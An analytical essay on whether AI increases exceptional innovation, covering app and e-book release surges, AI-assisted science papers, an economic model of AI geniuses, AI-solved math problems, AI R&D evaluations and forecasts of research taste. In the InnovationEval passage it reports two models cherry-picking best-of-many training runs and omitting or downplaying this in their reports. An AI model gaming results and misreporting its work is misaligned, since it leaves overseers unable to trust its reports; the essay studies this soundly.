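If AI makes developers much faster, releases of new software should rise sharply. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, the software developer Judge (2025) looked for such a rise and found that charts of new releases were "flat at best". Judge had also timed work done with and without AI. AI slowed the work by a median of 21 percent, though the difference could easily have been chance.

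The claim that there was no flood of new apps was soon out of date. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The Information reported that Sensor Tower's count then rose by 30 percent in 2025, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 235,800, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Another firm, Appfigures, put the increase for that quarter at 60 percent.

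The surge has continued since then. According to TechSpot (2026), developers added almost 560,000 apps between January and June. At that pace, the 2026 total will be about a quarter above the record of 890,000, which developers set in 2016 without today's AI tools. The current surge is therefore very large but not far outside past experience.

Demirer and colleagues checked whether people used the new apps. For the App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, they added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The number of new apps grew quickly in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and recovered modestly in Google Play after a long decline, but the total use of new apps didn't rise in any of the three.

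This is evidence about the best apps as well as the typical one. A few hits usually account for much of the use in such markets, so total use would probably have risen if the new apps had included many more hits.

The proportion of new apps that hardly anyone used also grew. In the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent during 2025. In the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps did not reach even small groups of users with unusual needs.

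The shares alone don't show that, however. In the App Store, the share of apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, a drop of one third. If the number of new apps rose by more than half, more of them reached ten ratings than before. With growth of 84 percent, the number reaching ten ratings would have risen by about 23 percent (0.14 × 1.84 ÷ 0.21 = 1.23). But an app with ten ratings can still be far from outstanding.

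Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of additional use. The new apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish an app but someone still has to test it, polish it and find out what users want. Or users may be slow to discover the good ones, because search rankings, recommendations and people's attention don't grow with the number of apps. If so, some of the apps from 2025 should gain users later. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data on coding agents, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

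Demand for apps as a whole has hardly grown. TechSpot reports that App Store downloads rose by 3 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in the first half of 2026. New apps therefore have to win most of their users from other apps. The slow growth in downloads suggests that, as a group, they didn't do so by being better than the older ones.

Reports about quality conflict. TechSpot describes copycat apps, apps that mishandle private data and apps that don't work as advertised. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that developers' pitches to the site have soared since late 2025, but that the mix of good and bad apps hasn't changed much. If that were true of the whole store, the number of good apps would have grown as fast as the total. But developers who pitch to a review site are probably more serious than most.

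TechSpot also says that the surge comes mainly from people with little or no coding experience. That would support Moore's prediction that easier tools will bring in new makers, and count against Westenberg's view that most people would rather buy software than make it. But TechSpot doesn't say how many of the new apps came from beginners.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Mine Better Innovation From the AI Gold Rush* summarises a study of more than 31,000 add-ons to the Firefox browser, small programs such as ad blockers and grammar checkers, between June 2021 and May 2023. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of new add-ons per category rose by 34.4 percent. The study separated new developers from experienced ones, and users rated the two groups' add-ons about equally.

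But the new add-ons were not more novel than existing ones. The researchers conclude that AI helped people make variations on familiar products rather than breakthroughs. The comparison alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because if the proportion of novel add-ons had stayed the same, the number of novel add-ons would have risen by about a third.

Updates to existing add-ons fell by 20 percent, which suggests that some developers neglected old products to make new ones. A count of new products doesn't include this decline. The data also end only six months after ChatGPT's launch, so they provide little evidence about current AI systems.

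### What happened to the best books

Books are a better test of quality than apps because Reimers and Waldfogel looked separately at the average book and at books near the top. Amazon released about 100,000 new English-language e-books a month in early 2022 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new titles as the busiest month of 2022.

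Reimers and Waldfogel ran samples of text from about 48,000 books through software that detects AI writing. The software found almost no AI writing in books published before 2023, but it flagged 30 percent of new books in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and more than 60 percent by late 2025. The estimated number of AI books accounts for nearly all the growth in releases.

The measure of quality was the number of ratings each book received, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. This number reflects popularity more than quality, but it tracks sales closely. Books with AI text received about 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month, and their average star rating was also lower.

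As a result, the average new book became less popular, and so did the book at any given percentile, such as the one more popular than 90 percent of the others. But a given percentage of books is a larger number when more are published. If the total rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the top 10 percent grows from 100 books to 300.

Reimers and Waldfogel therefore also compared books by rank, for example the 500th most popular new book in a category each month. In categories where releases grew faster, books at most ranks improved more, so readers had more moderately popular books to choose from. But they found no clear improvement among the top 200 in each category and month.

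A hypothetical example shows how a large increase in the number of books can help the middle of the market but hardly affect the top. Suppose people write 100,000 books a month, with normally distributed quality. AI then adds 200,000 books whose quality has the same spread but an average one standard deviation lower.

| Bar, relative to the average human-written book | Human-written books above it | AI books above it | Increase |
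|---|---|---|---|
| At the average | 50,000 | 31,730 | 63% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15,870 | 4,550 | 29% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2,275 | 270 | 12% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 135 | 6 | 5% |

The number of books triples, but the number above the highest bar rises by only 5 percent. That 5 percent is sensitive to improvements in the AI. By the same arithmetic, if the average AI book were as good as the average human-written one, the number of books above every bar would triple.

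The gap seems to be closing. In a second sample, covering eight narrower categories, AI books received about 89 percent fewer ratings than other books in 2023 and 78 percent fewer in 2025. Much of the remaining gap reflects who uses AI. More than 40 percent of recent books by new authors contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by established authors, and established authors who had sold poorly used it more than successful ones. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only a little over a third as large.

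They also estimated that AI books raised the benefit readers got from new books by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. These gains are small given that releases tripled. Established authors didn't publish less, and the quality of human-written books stayed about the same.

The finding about the top 200 books in each of 30 categories covers up to 6,000 books a month, which is too many to be a small elite. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged over the whole group, so they could have missed a few exceptional books. They also note that commercial success differs from cultural importance. A difficult novel that other writers admire for decades might get very few ratings in its first years.

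Newer evidence suggests that AI books have started to reach the bestseller lists. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) links 14,419 self-published novels to their daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. Novels with substantial AI text made up a large share of titles and a smaller share of sales, but still sold on a commercial scale. Krass, describing the research for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, quotes its conclusion that AI books took revenue and top ranks "through sheer volume of books alone", without competing on quality.

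This doesn't contradict Reimers and Waldfogel. A bestseller list always has a number one, so an AI novel can take the top place without being better than the book it displaced. An increase in AI bestsellers is therefore not evidence that there are more outstanding books.

### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations, according to *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Those who started out in junior roles also came to lead research projects 1.4 years sooner. The study, published in *Nature*, covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI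 methods, and it identified 310,957 of them.

The threefold difference in output between scientists who use AI and those who don't may not be due to AI alone, because those who take it up may already have been more ambitious, worked in richer laboratories or chosen more fashionable subjects. Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar and still found an advantage for those who used AI, which rules out some of these explanations. But scientists with similar early records can differ in ways that only become visible later, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

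The method may also exaggerate the difference. Hao and colleagues could identify AI users only from their papers, so someone who writes more papers has more chances to be identified. If every paper had a 1 percent chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have a 3 percent chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 would have a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26). AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect on productivity. The advantage also held among scientists who published continuously for several years, so this bias can't easily explain all of it.

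For outstanding work, the choice of topics may matter more than the number of papers. Hao and colleagues used another language model to map papers, placing those on similar subjects close together. They took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant paper. This distance was 4.6 percent shorter for papers that used AI, and it was shorter in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. The range of topics seems to have narrowed because scientists use AI where data are plentiful. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little data, so AI users may neglect them.

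Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scientists are crowding around popular problems rather than building new fields.

But the 4.6 percent difference is between AI papers and others, and doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, and scientists without AI continued to study everything else. Science would narrow if AI work displaced research on neglected topics, but the comparison can't show whether it did. Most of the data concern older kinds of machine learning, since chatbots became widespread only at the end of the period.

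Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) reviewed the newer evidence in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*. They cite a study of 2.1 million preprints (papers shared before journal review), in which researchers who adopted language models produced 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. They conclude that novelty and breakthroughs have not increased comparably.

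The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The studies that Castellacci and colleagues cite on novelty and breakthroughs appeared in 2011, 2020 and 2023, too early to measure the effects of current AI. They show that publications had been growing faster than breakthroughs for years before chatbots arrived. Castellacci and colleagues also mention the argument that AI will widen this gap if it speeds up writing papers but leaves other bottlenecks in place, which is a plausible prediction rather than a finding.

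### Checking the extra work

Reviewers have to check this additional work, and they can't always keep up. A user in *You should make a "How to make an extension" video*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum, quotes a notice from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about long waits for manual review. Mozilla was receiving up to four times as many new add-ons and versions as before.

Science may face the same problem. Castellacci and colleagues warn that leading journals and funding agencies may be unable to absorb the increase in submissions.

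More submissions don't necessarily mean more outstanding papers. The number of accepted papers is also a poor guide, because journals have limited space. To find out whether outstanding work has increased, someone would have to apply the same standard to papers from before and after submissions rose, for example by asking experts to compare them without knowing which year each came from.

Careful writing used to help reviewers judge which papers deserved attention. Castellacci and colleagues report that it has become a less reliable guide, because more complex language in AI-assisted manuscripts now tends to go with weaker substance. They also cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Reviewers now have more papers to read and must check details they could once take for granted.

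A similar problem can arise before anyone writes a paper. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the backlog of untested hypotheses will grow, and testing will become the bottleneck.

A longer backlog can still lead to better discoveries if scientists have good research taste, which is skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and one hypothesis in 20 would lead to an important result. AI then raises the number of hypotheses the laboratory generates from 20 to 200 a year. If the scientists choose at random, they will still find one important result every two years on average. If they could always recognise the best hypotheses, they would go from one important result a year to ten without running more experiments.

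## When AI does the exceptional work itself

In the laboratory with 200 hypotheses and time to test ten, the results depend on who chooses the ten. The third premise of the argument from rarity is that a tool raises innovation only through people who already have what exceptional work requires. This assumes that a person will always make such choices. If an AI system could choose as well as the best scientists, or find the answer without them, a company could run thousands of copies of it. The number of exceptional people would then no longer limit the number of exceptional results.

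### Geniuses in unlimited supply

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models an economy where AI does exceptional work itself. The economy has two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, as a junior doctor does when making a standard diagnosis. Geniuses create new knowledge, as a specialist does when a patient's symptoms fit no usual pattern. A manager decides who gets which question.

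The questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and at first only the one in the middle has a known answer. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so a routine worker can guess from the known one, but the guess becomes less reliable as the distance d from the known question grows. If a perfect answer is worth 1, a routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q on average. At distance q, which is less than half the line, guessing is no better than giving no answer. A genius always gets the exact answer, but at a cost of ηd², where η measures how hard it is to create new knowledge, so the answer's net value is 1 − ηd².

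When geniuses are scarce, the manager should send them where they improve most on a routine worker. Their advantage is

d/q − ηd² for distances up to q, and 1 − ηd² beyond that.

The table shows the values for q = 0.25 and η = 2. It also includes an AI genius, which has a higher penalty for distance (η = 3).

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Human genius's advantage over routine worker | AI genius |
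|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Scarce geniuses should therefore work just where existing knowledge stops being useful, rather than on the most remote questions. If new knowledge is very hard to create (η above 1/(2q²)), they should work a little closer to the known answer, at a distance of 1/(2ηq).

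Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are no better than human ones. The human lead over AI grows with distance, so human geniuses move to harder questions. At first, managers leave routine workers where they are, and AI takes over the easier part of the human geniuses' work, along with questions that nobody used to answer. In the long run, managers reassign everyone, and AI displaces all routine workers if its cost factor is at most 1/q². Since q is less than a half, 1/q² is more than 4, and an AI with a factor of 4 or less can give a useful answer to any question on the line. So an AI that can handle every question displaces all routine workers, even if it is much worse than the human geniuses.

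In the model, the rare people also matter much less after AI arrives. Suppose human geniuses can handle one question in ten. With the values in the table, their work raises the total value of all answers by about 34 percent before AI arrives. After AI has taken over everything it does better than routine workers, the total has more than doubled, and the human geniuses' work adds only 3 percent.

The 3 percent figure assumes that no answer is worth more than 1. If the value of answers were heavy-tailed and the most valuable ones lay far from existing knowledge, human geniuses would matter more. In the model, new answers also disappear after use, whereas in reality a published discovery gives routine workers a new starting point. Somebody also has to pose the questions and know how hard they are. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they treat AI as a replacement for workers, and suggest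 that people and AI working together may be more valuable.

### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

Several results from 2026 show AI doing work that would count as exceptional for a person, but the human contribution varied.

3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which the solver must set n unknowns to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three unknowns. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the number of steps needed must grow exponentially with n, and many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation, released ten days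 later, came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, where the weight of a link might be the length of cable between two towns. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

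The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or develop infinite speeds. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work.

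The human contribution to this proof is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof still depended on a rare expert's idea, which the agents then worked out. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force. It also relied heavily on AI. Tao (2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

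In a fourth case, the person involved was not a mathematician. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about a function connected with prime numbers. Anthropic reports that the model first tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. They found a new lower bound related to the function. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going". According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), Anthropic had announced the result by mid-August. A proof of the hypothesis itself, also made with AI, followed in November.

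These results contradict the third premise for at least one kind of work. In the 3-SAT case, the central idea didn't come from a person, and in the Riemann case, the person had no mathematical expertise for the tool to amplify. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the same hypothesis in the same month. Unless one company learned from the other, that suggests the result depended more on how capable AI models had become than on one gifted team.

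### Who posed the problems and who had access

People had posed all of these problems long before AI solved them. They had also agreed on what would count as a solution, and in mathematics other people or a computer can check a proof. So solving the problems didn't require judging which questions were worth asking, and that judgment is a large part of what makes some scientists exceptional.

Famous problems are also a biased sample of attempts. A company that solves one announces it, but has little reason to publish the problems its models failed to solve. Without knowing how many problems the companies tried, we can't calculate a success rate. The Riemann case, with 650 failed ideas, is one of the few with a published count of failures.

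Everyone named in these cases had expertise or special access. Khanna, Putterman and Song are specialists in algorithms who used a publicly available model. Sumner wasn't a mathematician, but worked at Anthropic and could use a model that the public couldn't. These cases are therefore weak evidence that people outside AI companies and specialist fields will soon make comparable discoveries.

Sumner's experience suggests that the obstacle for such people may be access rather than knowledge. The unreleased model produced 31 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the two sessions. At a hypothetical $50 per million, that output would cost $1,550, which many hobbyists could afford. If a similar model went on sale, somebody without mathematical training might do what Sumner did. They would still struggle to judge whether the result was correct or new, although machine-checked proofs make correctness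 easier to judge.

Access to advanced AI is widening, but mostly among people who already do research. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced ChatGPT models. This could help many latent innovators in poorly funded universities, but the offer doesn't cover a teenager who has never met a scientist.

### Research without a clear right answer

AI has done less well at research where success is harder to define or takes longer to confirm. The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval, a test of whether an AI system could invent a new AI training method as good as one that people had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol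 and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to generate ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results themselves.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after allowing for the extra time and excluding gains that broke the rules. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

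The models' reports also made the results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good because luck affects each run. If luck typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. A person would have to check everything such a system produced, which reduces the benefit of using it.

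SDPO is a demanding comparison, because researchers publish the ideas that worked and abandon many others. Most human researchers with the same equipment wouldn't have invented it either. So the test shows that these models couldn't match a successful human project, not that they were worse than a typical researcher.

The models had trouble with implementation as well as ideas. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Both models have since had successors, so the results may be out of date.

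Human researchers can also judge the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and that paper's authors assessed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two failures are little evidence about the true success rate, since even agents that succeeded 70 percent of the time would fail twice in a row in about one case in 11 (0.3² = 0.09).

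METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness in judgment. In one test, AI models designed new ways to evaluate AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The title of the fuller account by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, suggests that these weaknesses may not be permanent.

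Even within AI research, success varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Within that average, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to developing AI.

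Agrawal and colleagues' model would not have predicted this pattern. They assume that AI falls further behind the best people as questions get further from existing knowledge. An algorithm that overturns a widely used hypothesis seems much further from existing knowledge than routine company code. But a machine can check a proof, so developers can train AI on vast numbers of attempts at mathematics, whereas nobody can automatically score a choice of research direction.

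### Faster research without better judgment

AI can speed up research a lot even if it can't do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

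Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

A doubling of research speed is compatible with Epoch AI's results. If human judgment takes up half of a project's time, an AI system that did everything else instantly would double the speed without supplying any judgment. The number of exceptional people would still limit how many good ideas a company pursues, but each person would get through twice as many. Anthropic's internal models may also be better at judgment than the public ones that Owen and Bye tested.

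### Placing AI on the human scale

Forecasters who ask how fast AI could improve itself need to estimate what happens when its judgment catches up with people's. Some use the differences between human researchers as a measuring scale. The best-known example, the AI Futures Model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Coding skill determines how quickly a company can set up experiments, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one.

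The model assumes research taste follows a lognormal distribution. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5 (3.7^(1/3.1) = 1.53).

A 3.7-fold gap is modest compared with the differences in how much scientists publish. Publication counts roughly fit a lognormal curve with σ = 1, under which someone three standard deviations above the median publishes 20 times as much as the median person. But 3.7 is close to the gap in the personal factor that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for physicists. The logarithm of that factor had a variance of 0.21, so a physicist 3.1 standard deviations above the median would have about 4.1 times the median factor. This supports 3.7 only loosely, because the personal factor concerns citations per paper, not the value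 of experiments, and the physicists all had long careers.

In the model, AI systems replace the researchers they are better than, and a company's research taste is the average across its human and AI researchers. The table shows the effect if each AI system replaces one researcher and the company's original researchers follow the assumed distribution.

| AI's position among human researchers | AI's research taste (median researcher = 1) | Increase in the company's average taste |
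|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 0.65 | 2% |
| At the median | 1 | 12% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.5 | 46% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3 | 114% |
| 3.1 standard deviations above | 3.7 | 238% |

An AI system with the taste of a median researcher would therefore make little difference, while one that matched the best researcher would more than triple the company's average taste. If this is right, weak results on tests of judgment are little help in predicting how large the effect will be a few years later.

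In the model, AI's taste can keep rising past the best human's. Each time effective computing power multiplies by a given factor, AI's taste rises by the same number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median would have 13.7 times the median taste (3.7²). An AI that same distance higher still would have 51 times the median (3.7³).

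No human researcher is that far from the median, so nobody can check these multiples directly. The model's creators surveyed 12 people about differences within the human range. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, as the model assumes, the gain per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The ratio of the two was about 1.01 for an imagined population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one of 100. These results support the assumption, but the creators say to treat the survey with a huge grain of salt, and it doesn't cover anything beyond the best human.

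They also describe many of the model's values as intuitive guesses, and they set an upper limit on taste because they don't expect the multiplication to continue forever. They agree that a simple average is a poor way to combine people's taste. In an average, the top 0.3 percent of researchers contribute only about 1 percent of the total, but a company's best researchers often decide what everyone else works on. When they do, replacing only those few with better AI could matter more than replacing hundreds of others. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI have different strengths and choose better experiments together.

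Another objection is that a person's or machine's research taste may not be fixed. Researchers learn which experiments are promising from earlier ones, and that knowledge becomes less useful as a field moves on. An AI system with excellent taste would then still have to run many experiments to keep it.

### Converting better researchers into more researchers

Tom Davidson, who also models how AI might speed up AI research, asks how many additional average researchers would speed up progress as much as making the existing ones slightly better. In one of his illustrations, raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the same as tripling their number would. He then assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect.

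On these numbers, a genius who made progress ten times as fast would be about 5.7 standard deviations above average (1.5^5.7 ≈ 10) and would speed up progress as much as having about 500 times as many researchers (3^5.7 ≈ 500). Davidson acknowledges that perhaps no number of average researchers could do what a genius does. The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that adding researchers keeps helping however many there already are. Davidson hopes these two errors roughly cancel.

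The conversion depends on uncertain inputs. Davidson's preferred values imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast. When he recalculated using a survey of researchers at AI companies, he got only 2.2 times. An earlier version gave 1.5 times, until a reader pointed out that he had compared a team of top researchers with an actual company, which already employs some top researchers, instead of with a team of median researchers. Correcting the comparison raised the top researchers' estimated speed-up from 2.5 to 6.25 times.

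AI could also gain more from passing the best human than either method implies. A system that becomes the most capable researcher in the world might find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone before. Davidson suggests comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, since the best should already benefit from being more capable than everyone else. The speed-up from the tenth best to the best might be similar to the speed-up from the median to the best, even though the gap in ability is smaller. If so, each increase in computing power would speed up research by more than Davidson calculated.

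Both forecasting methods require placing an AI system at a point on a human scale, which is hard because its abilities are so uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, a result that would establish a researcher's career. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the same model and five others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A person who could produce the algorithm result would usually be good at related research tasks too, so an employer can infer a lot from one such achievement, but the same inference is much weaker for an AI system.

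### When people stop being the right reference class

The number of exceptional people can predict the number of exceptional results only if each result requires such a person. Well-defined problems with checkable answers no longer always require one, so the number of great mathematicians alive is now a poor guide to how many famous open problems will be solved next year. A better forecast would use the record of current AI systems on similar problems, including their failures.

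For research that depends on choosing good questions, the human base rate is still relevant, but forecasters may have to adjust it. Suppose an exceptional scientist spends 10 percent of the time on a project choosing the question, 80 percent finding the answer and 10 percent checking it. If AI takes over finding the answer, the scientist can complete five times as many projects (1 ÷ 0.2 = 5). The number of exceptional scientists still limits the number of results until AI or people of ordinary ability can choose the questions and check the answers.

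One way to find out which reference class applies is to study a field where the number of leading researchers has stayed the same while AI use has grown. If the number of results that pass a fixed high bar grows with the amount of computing, the number of leading researchers no longer limits progress. If it hardly changes, the human base rate is still informative.

The human base rate is also still the right one for estimating how many people will innovate. If a few companies run AI systems that make most discoveries, the innovation rate could rise enormously while exceptional human innovators stay as rare as they are now or become rarer.

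A base rate for AI must specify the population and period, as one for people must, and should also name the system and the kind of task. It goes out of date much faster than a base rate for people. For example, the share of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents could complete doubled between March and October.

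## Forecasting innovation rates from base rates

### The outside view

A base rate gives a forecaster a starting point. The harder decision is how far to move away from it because of what seems special about the case. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, propose a rule and illustrate it with an editor who expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type average 4,000. Suppose the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so they convert the 80 percent to 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1), on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect foresight. The prediction should then go six tenths of the way from the average to the hunch:

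4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

If the editor's hunches were worthless, the best prediction for every book would be 4,000, however brilliant the manuscript seemed.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned this advice into a routine called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the spread of their outcomes and places the new project within that spread. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's expert said that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

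Britain's transport department adopted the method in 2004. Flyvbjerg used the cost overruns of 172 completed road projects to calculate that planners who want an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should add 32 percent to their estimates. The figure for railways is 57 percent.

Nobody has records of 172 comparable tools for innovators. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes outside all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that changing the units can help. A forecaster can compare how far two very different engineering projects ran over budget, even if comparing their costs would be meaningless. For innovation, one could compare how much finished or outstanding work rose with how much raw output rose. AI tools raised developers' commits by 180 percent but their releases by only 30 percent.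 The number of new books tripled, with no clear improvement among the top 200 in each category. These cases suggest that finished or outstanding work rises much less than raw output, but two cases are a very small reference class.

A small reference class is especially misleading if a few tools matter far more than the rest. Suppose one tool in 50 multiplies innovation by ten. A forecaster who studies 20 past tools has a 67 percent chance of finding no such case (0.98²⁰ = 0.67), and will underestimate the average as a result. Kahneman and Tversky accept that their rule will rarely predict an exceptional outcome, but reply that anyone who tries to predict a few such outcomes will wrongly label many ordinary cases as exceptional. That seems right for a publisher, who loses money on every false alarm. It is less convincing when missing one exceptional case would do more harm than many false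 alarms.

### Two ways to misuse the figures

The share of people who become innovators depends on present conditions and can change. About 1 percent of Americans patent over a lifetime, but Bell and colleagues estimated that the number of inventors could quadruple if everyone invented at the rate of the most favoured group. A forecast that kept the rate at 1 percent could therefore be wrong by a factor of four, even though that figure is accurate today. Forecasters also shouldn't assume that every latent innovator will start inventing when a new tool arrives, because many lack mentors or contacts, which the tool may not provide.

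The second mistake is to treat adoption as innovation. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites two measures of adoption. Between the start and end of the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000. At Anthropic, the share of AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to more than 26 percent in August. For output, Patel cites METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has become about twice as fast.

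The figures cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, spending on agents rose sevenfold, and assuming that research sped up by the same factor would give a figure far above METR's estimate. Some of the extra spending presumably went on experiments that failed or that nobody would have bothered to run before.

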